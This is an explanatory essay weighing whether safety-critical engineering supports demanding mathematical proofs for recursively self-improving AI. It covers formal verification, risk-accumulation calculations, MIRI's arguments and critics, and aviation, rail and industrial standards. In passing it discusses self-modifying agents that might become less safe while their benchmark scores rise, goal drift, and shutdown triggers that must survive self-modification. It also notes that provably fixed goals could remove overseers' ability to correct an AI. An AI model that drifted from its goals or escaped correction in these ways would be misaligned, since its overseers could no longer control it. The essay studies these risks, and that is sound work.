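# Whether safety-critical practice supports demanding proofs for recursively self-improving AI

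## Formal proof, testing and self-improving AI

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or hardware design meets a written specification for every input the specification covers. Engineers use it mainly where a fault would have serious consequences. Chip makers are its best-known users, and others have applied it to flight and rail control systems and pacemakers, according to *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI. Since the mid-2000s, some AI researchers have argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would need this kind of assurance too.

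The argument for demanding proofs starts from two features of recursively self-improving AI. Such a system may change itself a very large number of times, and once it is more capable than people, nobody may be able to correct it after a change goes wrong. If each change carries its own small chance of corrupting the system, failure becomes nearly certain over enough changes. Tests leave that chance in place, but a proof need not, because a long proof is as reliable as a short one so long as the underlying logic is consistent. Chip designers already use proofs for parts of circuits that they cannot patch after sale. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) concludes bluntly: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The same article claims only that proofs add confidence, and MIRI did not expect anyone to verify an entire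 AI, suggesting instead that designers might make only a top control layer suitable for proof. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and calls mathematical proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI of human-level generality, since no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood.

Critics accept that proof works where industry uses it but deny that this supports demanding proofs for self-improving AI. Industries prove small components whose design stays fixed and whose correct behaviour engineers can state exactly. MIRI's own survey quotes two specialists, Bowen and Hinchey, who wrote in 1995 that projects rarely apply formal methods to everything. In CICS, an IBM transaction system that people often cite as a major success, the formal work covered about a tenth of the system. A self-improving AI would be very large and would keep changing, and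 nobody knows how to specify formally what it must never do. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), an essay on a discussion site for AI safety researchers, adds that today's drones come with no proof that they cannot crash, although such a proof would be worth a great deal of money. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, argues that whoever proves an AI safe relative to a model of the world must still show that the model matches the world.

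### Specifications, tests and machine-checked proofs

A specification is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what a system must do or must never do. For a program that sorts a list, it might require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list could be proved to meet the specification.

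To prove that a program meets its specification, an engineer first needs a mathematical description of what each instruction does to the values in the computer's memory. The theorem then has the form "for every input that satisfies these preconditions, the output satisfies this condition". The proof assumes nothing about the input except the preconditions, so it covers every such input without the engineer having to run the program.

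Testing means running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. It can reveal bugs, but it doesn't show what happens on inputs that nobody tried. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with an unusually thorough proof, say the main advantage of verification is that it can show that bugs are absent.

People make mistakes in proofs, however. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme whose designers published a four-page security proof in 2007. Two years later other cryptographers showed that the scheme was easy to break, and the proof turned out to contain an error. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle exist to catch such errors. The user writes the proof in a formal language, usually with much automatic help, and a small trusted program inside the assistant accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.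 A proof is machine-checked if every step passes. The check is the same whether a person, a search program or an AI found the proof. Developers keep the trusted program small because a bug in it could let a false theorem through.

### A worked example: the average of two integers

Suppose a function averages two signed 32-bit integers, a and b, by returning (a + b) / 2. A signed 32-bit integer ranges from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A tester tries 2 and 4 and gets 3, then 1,000 and 3,000 and gets 2,000. If both inputs are 2,147,483,647, the average is the same number, but the sum is 4,294,967,294, which exceeds that maximum. Typical hardware wraps the sum around by subtracting 2^32, which leaves −2, so the function returns −1.

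Each input has 2^32 possible values, so there are 2^64 pairs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years.

A proof attempt exposes the fault immediately. The specification requires the result to equal half the true sum, suitably rounded, where the true sum is calculated by ordinary arithmetic with no upper limit. The proof therefore needs the machine's sum to equal the true sum, which happens only if the true sum fits in 32 bits. None of the assumptions guarantees this, so the proof cannot be completed. The documentation of SBV, a tool that passes such questions to automatic solvers, includes this calculation. The tool returned a violation with both inputs equal to 2,147,483,647.

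One repair is to compute a + (b − a) / 2, with the precondition that 0 ≤ a ≤ b. The difference b − a then lies between 0 and b, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Adding half of that difference to a gives at most b, which fits. In ordinary arithmetic a + (b − a) / 2 equals (a + b) / 2, and because a is a whole number, rounding gives the same result in both. This proves the repair correct for every pair the precondition allows. If a caller ignores the precondition, the subtraction can overflow, as it does when a is the lowest possible value and b is the highest.

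The example slightly understates what testing can do. A quarter of all 2^64 pairs overflow, so a tester who drew numbers at random from the full range would usually hit the bug within a few tries. Testers miss it because they pick numbers like the ones they expect in use. Random testing is much worse at finding rare faults. If the function failed on only one pair, random testing at a billion pairs a second would take centuries on average to find it.

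The bug has also occurred in real software. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported it in the binary search routine he had written for Java's standard library. It had gone unnoticed for about nine years because it appears only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more. A textbook program that Jon Bentley had tested and proved correct contained the same bug for two decades. Bentley described the faulty line as setting a variable to the average of two others, but with 32-bit integers the sum can overflow and give the wrong result. A proof therefore exposes the bug only if it takes the machine's limits into account. Bloch's fix for the C language needed correcting two years later, after a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Bloch advised both proving programs correct and testing them.

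### What a proof leaves out

The seL4 developers list the assumptions behind their proof in *What the Proofs Assume*. They assume that the hardware behaves as their model predicts, that about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code (in the version for ARM processors) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the system in a sound initial state. Their proof that secrets do not leak does not cover leaks through timing. They also assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, though they consider errors there much less likely than errors in the assumptions about the machine. These assumptions are considerable, but they are few and explicit enough for a reviewer to examine each one. Without the proof, the reviewer would have to trust many thousands of lines of code.

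No proof shows that the specification captures what people wanted. MIRI thought this problem was harder for AI than for ordinary safety or security work, because specifying "friendliness", its word for being reliably good for people, involves a lot of philosophy. A proof about software also doesn't guarantee what happens in the world. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. The essay cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software; the tool could not address the rest.

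According to MIRI, Yudkowsky's early argument probably concerned proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world. Proof-level assurance is confidence about that structure only. The objection that nobody can prove what an AI will do to the world is therefore strong against anyone who promises such a guarantee, but weaker against MIRI's version of the argument.

### Safety-critical systems and systems that change themselves

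A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or cause comparable harm. Flight controls and pacemakers are standard examples. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Nusser (2009) adds that wrong decisions in such fields often cannot be corrected. MIRI called self-improving AI "world-critical" to indicate that the possible harm would be much larger.

A system self-modifies when it changes its own code, weights (the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network) or goals, or builds its own successor. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example, a coding agent that picks a new feature, adds it to its own code and attempts a set of programming tasks. The system archives versions that still run and can still edit code, and builds later versions from them. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to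 repair, rose from 20% to 50%, while the underlying language model stayed the same. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with benchmark tests because, they write, proving this is "impossible in practice" for most changes. Those tests measure programming skill, so a change could raise the score and also make the agent less safe.

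Recursive self-improvement is repeated self-modification in which each version is better at making the next. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, contrasts a system that "gets better at getting better" with a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to itself. The latter might gain 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with settling the term's meaning in later writings on "seed AI".

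The definition of recursive self-improvement does not require a single program that edits its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Present practice is closer to this. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said that it had not reached that point. The difference between a self-editing program and a company's development process matters a great deal for the argument about proof. It is already hard to prove a theorem about a program's edits to its own code, but the most important changes in a company's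 process include training new weights, and it is much less clear what would have to be proved about those.

Recursive self-improvement requires a way to judge whether a change is an improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the evaluation methods from formal verification, the strongest, to a system's assessment of its own work, the weakest. Researchers had demonstrated stronger improvement with stronger methods. Nearly all the papers concern what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which the evaluation method is external and fixed. They see the greatest safety stakes in open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard by which it judges improvement.

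Agent foundations is research that uses mathematics and logic to study how idealised agents reason, choose and build successors. The name comes from a MIRI research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Its topics include decision theory, reasoning under uncertainty about logical facts, and "Vingean reflection", the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agenda also covers error-tolerant designs, so it did not depend on getting everything right the first time.

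### Three reasons for proof and three conditions for it

Advocates of proof give three reasons for it. First, a failure may be irreversible, and testing, releasing and repairing a system makes sense only while somebody can still repair it. Second, tests cannot show that a system meets an extremely low failure rate, because engineers cannot run it long enough to observe that rate, just as nobody can try 2^64 pairs of integers. Third, attackers can exploit faults that ordinary use might never reach. If a fault occurs on one pair in 2^64, an opponent who has read the code can work out which pair it is and supply it.

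Proof is also possible only when a program is small, has a fixed design and has a precise specification. The averaging function meets all three conditions. It is a single line, its design doesn't change, so a theorem proved today will still hold for the program that runs next year, and everyone agrees on what an average is. Critics say a self-improving AI would meet none of these conditions. Proving only a top control layer, as MIRI suggested, would help with size, but the layer would still have to survive the system's rewriting of itself, and someone would still have to state exactly what it must prevent.

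## The early argument that self-modifying AI needs proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, developed the argument between 2005 and 2013 in mailing-list posts, a book chapter, blog debates and a technical paper. No single text contains all of it. For most of that time MIRI was called the Singularity Institute. It called its goal "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose benevolent motives stay stable while it improves itself.

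The argument grew out of Yudkowsky's reply to people who thought Friendly AI was impossible because an AI with access to its own source code could remove any constraint its programmers had built in. He answered that the AI would also need a motive to do so. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill if he knew it would make him want to kill people. In the same way, most goals should survive an AI's self-modifications, provided that the AI correctly predicts what each modification will do. Such predictions are difficult. A well-meaning AI could make a mistake while editing itself, and the edited version might not want to undo it.

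### The chip that nobody can patch

In a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky proposed a remedy from the chip industry, formal proof. He called it "a good idea if the chip has 155 million transistors" and its makers cannot issue a patch later. Intel had learned how expensive such a fault could be from the Pentium's division bug in 1994. He thought the great merit of formal proof was that a proof of ten billion steps is "just as reliable as a proof ...".

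He explained that engineers obtained such proofs by dividing the work between people and programs. Theorem-proving programs could not verify a whole design alone, because the number of possible proofs to search grows exponentially. Human mathematicians can find much harder proofs, but they make mistakes. So an engineer chooses the intermediate results and leaves the detailed steps to a proof program and its checker. A true AI might combine human inventiveness with the reliability of a program, and so keep its goals through many changes to itself.

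Yudkowsky had made the same point in a 2005 mailing-list comment that MIRI quotes, adding that the axioms must be consistent. He hoped that provably correct rewrites would become manageable once an AI could reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician. He admitted that this meant solving AI first, but replied that designing an AI was already the goal.

In both a chip and a long series of self-modifications, everything has to be right, so small chances of error accumulate. If each of 155 million transistors carried an independent one-in-a-hundred-million chance of a design error, about 79% of designs would contain at least one. But engineers can study a chip's whole finished design before anyone manufactures it, while an AI's changes come one after another, each made by the version that the previous change produced. The chapter also refers to proving "a chip" valid, whereas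 chip makers prove parts of one.

The chapter also notes that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program even multiplies correctly, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they deliberately choose designs they understand. By the same reasoning, a provable AI would need to be designed for proof from the start, and nobody could expect to add the proofs later to a system that had grown by accumulating whatever worked.

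### The premises

Put together from the texts of these years, the argument runs as follows.

1. A self-improving AI will modify itself a very large number of times.
2. Nobody outside the system will be able to correct it after a change that damages its goals.
3. Tests cannot make the risk of each such change small enough.
4. Proofs add no fresh risk at each step. If the axioms are true, so is every theorem that follows from them, however many theorems there are.
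5. The changes take place inside a computer chip, which behaves predictably enough for a proof about the code to hold for the running program.

Changes that could damage the AI's goals therefore need proofs, or something else that adds no fresh risk.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, wanted a guarantee that would survive a billion successive modifications. Two years later, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of a million. Neither text derives its figure, so the number of modifications is an assumption. Yudkowsky thought his case would hold even if the AI's rise in ability took two years. A billion modifications in two years is about sixteen a second, which leaves roughly a hundred million operations of a 2 GHz processor core for each. That is conceivable for a program that edits small pieces of its own code, but not for one that retrains a large neural network each time. The self-editing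 coding agent that Zhang and colleagues built in 2025 went through 80 rounds.

Yudkowsky defended the premise about outside correction in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson said that if the AI's rise took two years and it became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. His reply makes the premise depend on secrecy as well as on the AI's abilities. Other critics accepted in 2012 that nobody could make a very rapidly improving AI safe by trial and error, but they doubted that the first human-level AI would improve so quickly. During a slower rise, some people could keep weaker systems under control while others finished one that deserved trust.

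*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post that introduced a paper by Yudkowsky and his colleague Herreshoff, states the premise about tests most carefully. According to the post, average scores on a set of test problems are unsuitable for judging changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as a change to the code that represents or interprets the AI's goals. Other changes could still be tested, so the number that need more than tests may be far below a billion. If only one change in a million could damage the goals, a billion changes would include a thousand dangerous ones.

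Yudkowsky and colleagues called the chip an "almost perfectly deterministic environment". Hardware does occasionally fail, so a defender of the argument suggested proving that the whole program would still work if any single instruction went wrong. Only two or more faults together could then do harm. If two independent faults each have a one in ten billion chance of occurring, the chance of both is one in 10^20.

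### How small risks accumulate

Suppose each modification has a chance p of ruining the AI's goals, regardless of how earlier modifications turned out. The goals survive N modifications with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends almost entirely on the product of p and N.

| Risk at each step | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
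|---|---|---|
| 10^-11 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 10^-10 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 10^-9 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10^-8 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 10^-6 | 63% | practically 100% |

Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that anyone who leaves a chance of failure at each step is "100% doomed". Over a billion steps, that is nearly true if the risk per step is one in a hundred million, but not if it is one in a hundred billion. But no feasible amount of testing could show that the risk was that low. With less careful methods, failure becomes likely in far fewer steps, since a 1% risk at each of 80 steps adds up to a 55% chance of failure.

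Even with a proof, the axioms may be false or the specification may omit something important. Let q be the chance of such a fault, which is present from the start and affects every step alike. The total risk after N steps is then at most q + (1 − q)(1 − (1 − p)^N). If q is 10% and the per-step risk p is zero, the total is 10% after ten steps or a billion. If p is 10^-8, it rises to almost 100% after a billion steps. Yudkowsky wanted to eliminate a "conditionally independent" chance of failure, one that remains at each step even if all the earlier steps went well. He claimed only that proof would stop the total risk from growing with the number of changes, not that it would make an AI safe.

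### Objections to the calculation

The formula treats p as constant, but the total risk can stay small if p falls quickly enough. A participant in an online discussion of MIRI's work pointed out that risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to only about 1.1%, however many steps there are. If the risk at step i is 0.01/i, the total reaches about 19% after a billion steps and keeps rising towards certainty, whereas with 0.01/i² it never reaches 1.7%.

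The respondent asked what would make the risks fall. People or weaker AIs might solve many problems for the system, but the respondent found both the amount of help and the time available implausible, and thought it absurd that anyone could know these well enough to justify such probabilities. The objector offered the comparison of the Chinese economy, whose growth had become steadily more dependable after long stagnation. But an economy is full of people who notice problems and can act on them, and the argument's premise is that a self-improving AI has nobody like that around it. Someone else suggested that the AI could spend its growing computing power on checking each change more thoroughly, but noted that this policy would have to come from somewhere, and that a designer might equally well produce an AI that accepts a risk of 10^-10 every time.

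A separate objection was that flaws in successive versions cannot be independent, because the design either contains a flaw that spoils some share of its modifications or doesn't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it contains a flaw that would spoil one change in a million. Over a billion changes, such a flaw would almost certainly spoil at least one, so the total risk is about 50%, whereas treating the changes as independent would put it near 100%. Clean changes are also evidence that the flaw is absent. If the flaw would spoil one change in ten, ten clean changes reduce the chance that it exists from 50% to about 26%. If it would spoil one in a million, ten clean changes barely reduce that chance.

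This is a fair correction to "100% doomed", which holds only if the design is known to have a continuing risk, but it weakens the case for proof less. The person who raised the objection thought that Yudkowsky already knew this and was warning about designers who build such a flaw into their system. A proof could settle whether a design contains a rare flaw of that kind, while a short run of successes could not.

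Other critics said the calculation wrongly treats every error as permanent. The fourth or tenth generation of the system might solve a problem that the original designers could not. If later versions repaired 99% of errors in time, a risk of 10^-8 per step would fall to 10^-10, and the total risk over a billion steps would drop from near certainty to about 10%. Defenders answered that the errors that matter most affect the AI's own judgement about what to change. An AI with a bug that makes it mislabel bugs has no reason to look for that bug, and may add more.

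The critics then imagined a half-finished AI that works imperfectly and corrects itself as it learns what its makers intended. The defenders replied that selection may well correct errors that make a system less effective, because ineffective versions do badly, but it doesn't favour one goal over another that an equally effective system might pursue. An AI can learn what its makers intended without coming to care about it, just as it can learn the mass of the Moon. It will want to return to its original purpose only if it has kept that wish through all its changes, which the proofs were supposed to ensure. Critics could still point to companies such as Google, which change constantly and try to preserve what they value without proving anything, although companies have managers and courts to correct them.

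A critic of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why statistics would not be enough, since statistical methods can yield conclusions with an error probability as low as 10^-100. This is true of averages, since about 1.2 million independent samples are enough to estimate the mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 at that level of confidence. But a failure rate known only to within 0.01 could still be 1%, which is far too high over a billion steps. A defender replied that bounding the failure rate itself at 10^-100 would take about 10^100 trials if the problem had no structure to exploit, and that the trials would have to match real conditions exactly. The critic retorted that nobody can prove anything about a problem without structure either. The defender was willing to accept a tiny per-step risk from statistics, "and not be picky about the source", as long as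 the assumptions were true. On this view, the requirement is that risk does not accumulate, and proof is one way to meet it.

### Steinhardt's martingale

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, doubted that an AI needed to prove its self-modifications safe, or that it could. He also thought MIRI distinguished too sharply between self-modification and ordinary learning, which changes a system all the time. He agreed that risk must not accumulate over a very long run, but believed mathematics offered other ways to prevent this. He gave the example of a martingale, a random process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Such a process can carry some risk at every step, as long as each chance of moving towards failure is balanced by a chance of moving away from it.

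When someone asked which quantity was supposed to behave like this, Benja Fallenstein, who later co-wrote MIRI's agent foundations agenda, worked out a version. In it, a civilisation wants to survive for ever, and X_t is the share of the universe's resources that it controls at time t, from 0 to 1. If X ever falls to 0, it stays there. For an AI, X would measure some quality of the system that reaches 0 exactly when a catastrophe happens. Fallenstein supposed that the civilisation finds a strategy under which its expected share never falls, so that E[X_(t+1) | I_t] ≥ X_t, where I_t is everything it knows at time t. Steinhardt noted that this is properly called a submartingale. The bound follows in four steps.

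1. Applying the condition again and again from the start gives E[X_t] ≥ X_0 for every later time t.
2. X_t is 0 after a failure and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value cannot exceed the chance of having survived: E[X_t] ≤ P(X_t > 0).
3. Together these give P(X_t > 0) ≥ X_0 at every time t.
4. Because failure is permanent, the chance of survival can only fall as time passes, and the chance of never failing is the limit it approaches. No value along the way is below X_0, so the limit isn't either: P(never failing) ≥ X_0.

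A civilisation that starts with X at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of surviving for ever, even if it runs some risk at many steps.

Fallenstein was not convinced that this helped, because the condition seemed mostly to restate the wish for a positive chance of never failing. For example, if X starts at 0.9 and each step carries a 1% risk of failure, X must grow by a factor of 1/0.99 after each success to keep its expected value from falling. After ten successes X is about 0.995, and an eleventh step with the same risk would require it to exceed 1, which is impossible. The condition thus rules out a constant risk by definition, but does not show the designer how to remove it.

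Steinhardt still thought the rephrasing was valuable because it suggested a rule for action. An AI could take a risk only if it expected to learn something that would lower later risks. Its designers could write a single function combining the danger to humanity with the AI's knowledge of the world and of what people want, and forbid any action that would worsen the function's expected value. Another participant could not see where the basic statistical guarantees would come from. Testing provides them only while new situations resemble the tested ones, and every change of context breaks them. Nobody in the exchange named a quantity that one could measure in an AI. The proof approach had a similar gap, since nobody had a formal definition of friendliness to prove things about.

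### Safeguards short of proof

Some participants in the 2012 discussion preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards, such as confining the AI, shutting it down if it did something forbidden, and building cautious limits into its goals. Because the AI would have to defeat every safeguard, each additional one lowers the risk unless they all fail together. Yudkowsky accepted such measures only as fallbacks. He thought they might warn designers that their main approach had failed, but that the designers would be tempted to correct the symptom and carry on. A shutdown trigger also has to survive the AI's changes to itself, so the AI's goals must favor keeping it, and nobody knew how to arrange that.

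He had another reason for high standards, which doesn't depend on adding up risks. He argued that people who settle for a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working never examine it closely enough to discover that its real chance is close to zero. On this view, attempting a proof exposes confusion. This is a good reason to attempt proofs, but it doesn't show that every unproved plan will fail.

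### What MIRI asked for and what it denied

MIRI compared "provably Friendly AI" to "provably secure" encryption. A typical security proof shows that anyone who could break the scheme efficiently could also solve a certain mathematical problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be hard. MIRI expected proofs about AI to help in the same limited way. It denied asking for a proof that an AI's actions will turn out well for people, and in 2013 its staff were trying to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly AI" because so many people understood it that way.

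*Provably safe systems* comes much closer to demanding proof of good outcomes. Tegmark and Omohundro distinguish a world where advanced AI turns out to be safe from one where humanity has extremely high confidence that it is safe. They hold that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define formal "guardrails" around what may happen in them. They would require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. The objection that a model may not match the world therefore applies in full to their proposal.

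Yudkowsky asked for proofs about each self-rewrite. He suggested that the theorem might be roughly that if the transistors on the chip behave as they should, the AI running on it will always try to be Friendly. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he applied the guarantee to the criterion the AI uses to search for actions, not to the actions' consequences. Yudkowsky and colleagues explained the difference with the chess computer Deep Blue. Nobody could tell from inspecting Deep Blue that it would win, but an inspection might show that it searched for winning positions. They argued that proof mattered more for rewrites than for tactics because an AI whose tactic fails can revise its model of the world and try again.

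Such a theorem would have considerable limits. Yudkowsky acknowledged that cosmic rays could still corrupt the hardware. Someone would also have to define "try to be Friendly" exactly, including how the AI learns about the world and how it recognises the things that matter to people in its own picture of the world. And the guarantee would protect bad goals as effectively as good ones. In Yudkowsky's default scenario in 2008, an AI's goals drift through haphazard changes until it becomes clever enough to guarantee its own rewrites, after which its goals are fixed permanently. Critics later complained that if an AI's goals are provably fixed, its makers lose the chance to tell it to stop when it does something wrong.

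The most modest use of proof was as a toy model. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* concerns idealised agents that approve building very similar successors with the same goals, like identical tiles repeating across a floor. It uses formal logic because logic already has good tools for reasoning about reasoning, although it calls logic a poor fit for most of the real world. Even in this simplified setting, agents met the "Löbian obstacle", a difficulty with trusting one's own proof system. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) found in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that, because of this obstacle, agents that reason from the standard axioms of mathematics cannot justify obviously correct self-modifications.

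The post defends this work by analogy with chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is very far from building Deep Blue, but someone who can't explain even that must be confused about the game. A critic in the discussion replied that a self-improving AI might resemble any of perhaps ten billion different models, and that the Chinese economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own scoring rules, deserved as much attention as a logical agent. Yudkowsky conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that solving the Löbian problem would bring anyone closer to a Friendly AI. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for researchers to tell whether a proposed solution worked. This is a reasonable argument for doing research in logic, but it doesn't support requiring developers to prove their systems correct.

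### Whether the reasons shifted

In 2014 a critic accused MIRI of changing its justification for studying logic. According to the critic, MIRI first argued that people could neither confine nor test a self-improving AI, so they had to get it provably right on the first attempt. After others attacked that argument, MIRI said that logic merely supplied toy models, and continued the same research. The critic thought the new reason was better but distrusted anyone who changes reasons and still concludes that the original plan is best.

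A MIRI staff member answered that the organisation wanted a sufficient guarantee of stable friendly behaviour before any point of no return, and had never expected a definite proof. Testing and failure analysis require knowing more about a system than anyone knew about advanced AI, whereas logic let researchers study the outline of the problem straight away. Another participant asked where anyone from MIRI had said that the AI must be provably right first time, and what this could mean, since nobody can write a formal specification of the whole universe.

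The dated texts support only part of the charge. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gave the toy-model reason in 2013, alongside the argument about accumulating risk, so MIRI didn't invent it in reply to the critic. But the strength of the claim about proofs did vary. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky presented proofs as one way an AI might keep its goals. That December, in a post that MIRI quotes, he called provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modification "the only way I can see" to aim precisely enough for a Friendly AI. The suggestion in the 2013 post was only that something like mathematical reasoning may suit certain changes at certain stages. A few months later, MIRI published the article with the much blunter slogan that an AI definitely won't work if nobody has proved it correct.

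The same article shows how the misunderstanding arose. Its author had not found any place where Yudkowsky used the phrase "provably Friendly". A year later, MIRI added several passages that a reader had found, including a 2008 post that used the words "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining them. Readers who thought MIRI wanted a proof of safety were wrong about its considered position, but their mistake was partly understandable.

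### The later answer

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Yet on the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* They think that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any proof about the real world depends on assumptions that may be false. Their example is Rowhammer, an attack that alters a cell of computer memory without writing to it, even though a proof based on the circuit diagram might rule this out. In 2010, Yudkowsky and his colleagues had relied on the predictability of chips to explain why strong guarantees might be possible. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that even an attainable proof would probably not be worth pursuing, and that society is right to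 take justified risks.

Strictly, the answer rejects only proof of good outcomes, which MIRI had already disclaimed in 2013, and does not mention proofs about self-rewrites. But it describes a different danger. The early argument concerned designers who had given an AI good goals and needed to preserve them through a billion changes, so even a one-in-a-billion risk at each change was too high. If Anyone Builds It describes developers who grow an AI with drives only loosely related to what they intended, and expects this to go wrong by default. Requiring proofs that such an AI's successors kept its goals would only preserve the unintended drives. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a car heading for a cliff, and say the driver should stop rather than worry about faulty seat belts.

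## What safety rules ask for in aviation, rail, industry and security

The rules for aircraft, trains and chemical plants mostly don't require mathematical proof, even where a software failure could kill. The early argument for proofs uses the chip industry as a model of how engineers behave when a mistake would be too damaging. If that model held generally, these rules would require proof wherever lives were at risk. Four standards cover these fields and computer security. Each has several levels, with the strictest requirements at the highest.

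| Standard | Highest level | Mathematical proof | What a builder may do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 (aircraft) | Level A | Permitted | Test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise |
| EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 (rail) | SIL 4 | Highly recommended | Static analysis; tests are mandatory either way |
| IEC 61508 (industrial control) | SIL 4 | Highly recommended | Other techniques, with reasons that satisfy an assessor |
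| Common Criteria (security products) | EAL7 | Required, for the design | Apply for a lower level |

### The four standards at their highest level

RTCA and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write standards for aircraft electronics, issued DO-178C in 2011. At Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer must show, normally by testing, that the program meets all its requirements. Under the older DO-178B, formal methods could add to the prescribed tests but not necessarily replace them. The supplement DO-333 now lets proofs replace some tests. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, quote its statement that formal methods "might be used in a very selective manner" or might supply most of the evidence.

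Test coverage has no meaning for a proof, so a manufacturer that accepts this offer must instead justify every assumption behind the proof and show that the requirements specify an output for every input. It must also check that no output depends on data it shouldn't depend on, and look for code that serves no requirement. People have to review the code to find such code, because any practical proof tool would miss some of it. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements.

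They also report that, between the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 and their article in 2013, nobody had attributed a death to avionics software that implemented its requirements wrongly. Manufacturers achieved this almost entirely with tests and reviews. The record excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were wrong, and they say that errors in fielded systems tend to be errors in the requirements.

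In rail, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), published as EN 50716, replaces EN 50128, and national bodies had until 30 October 2026 to withdraw conflicting standards. It grades software from Basic Integrity up to safety integrity level (SIL) 4. For software components at SIL 3 and 4, it rates formal proof "highly recommended" and testing "mandatory". It approves two combinations of techniques for these components. Both include testing and a measure of test coverage, but one adds formal proof and the other adds static analysis, which means examining the code without running it, so a builder may omit the proof but not the tests. Formal proof is also highly recommended for the data that adapt a system to a particular line, but neither approved combination for data includes it.

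MathWorks, which sells design software to the industry, says the new standard raised formal methods to "highly recommended" at all four SILs. This is true for modelling, but formal methods are one of ten techniques with that rating, and the builder need choose only one of the ten. For proofs about components at SIL 1 and 2, the rating is still "recommended". CENELEC also warns that nobody yet knows how to prove that a fairly complex safety program has no faults, especially faults in its specification and design.

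IEC 61508, a safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers nearly everything except avionics and medical equipment. According to *Safety Standards’ Recomendations*, a lecture slide about the draft standard, it "highly recommends" formal proofs for modules at safety integrity level (SIL) 4. Builders can decline such a recommendation, but under the hardware part of the standard they must give detailed reasons for omitting a highly recommended technique, according to Omron, a maker of control equipment.

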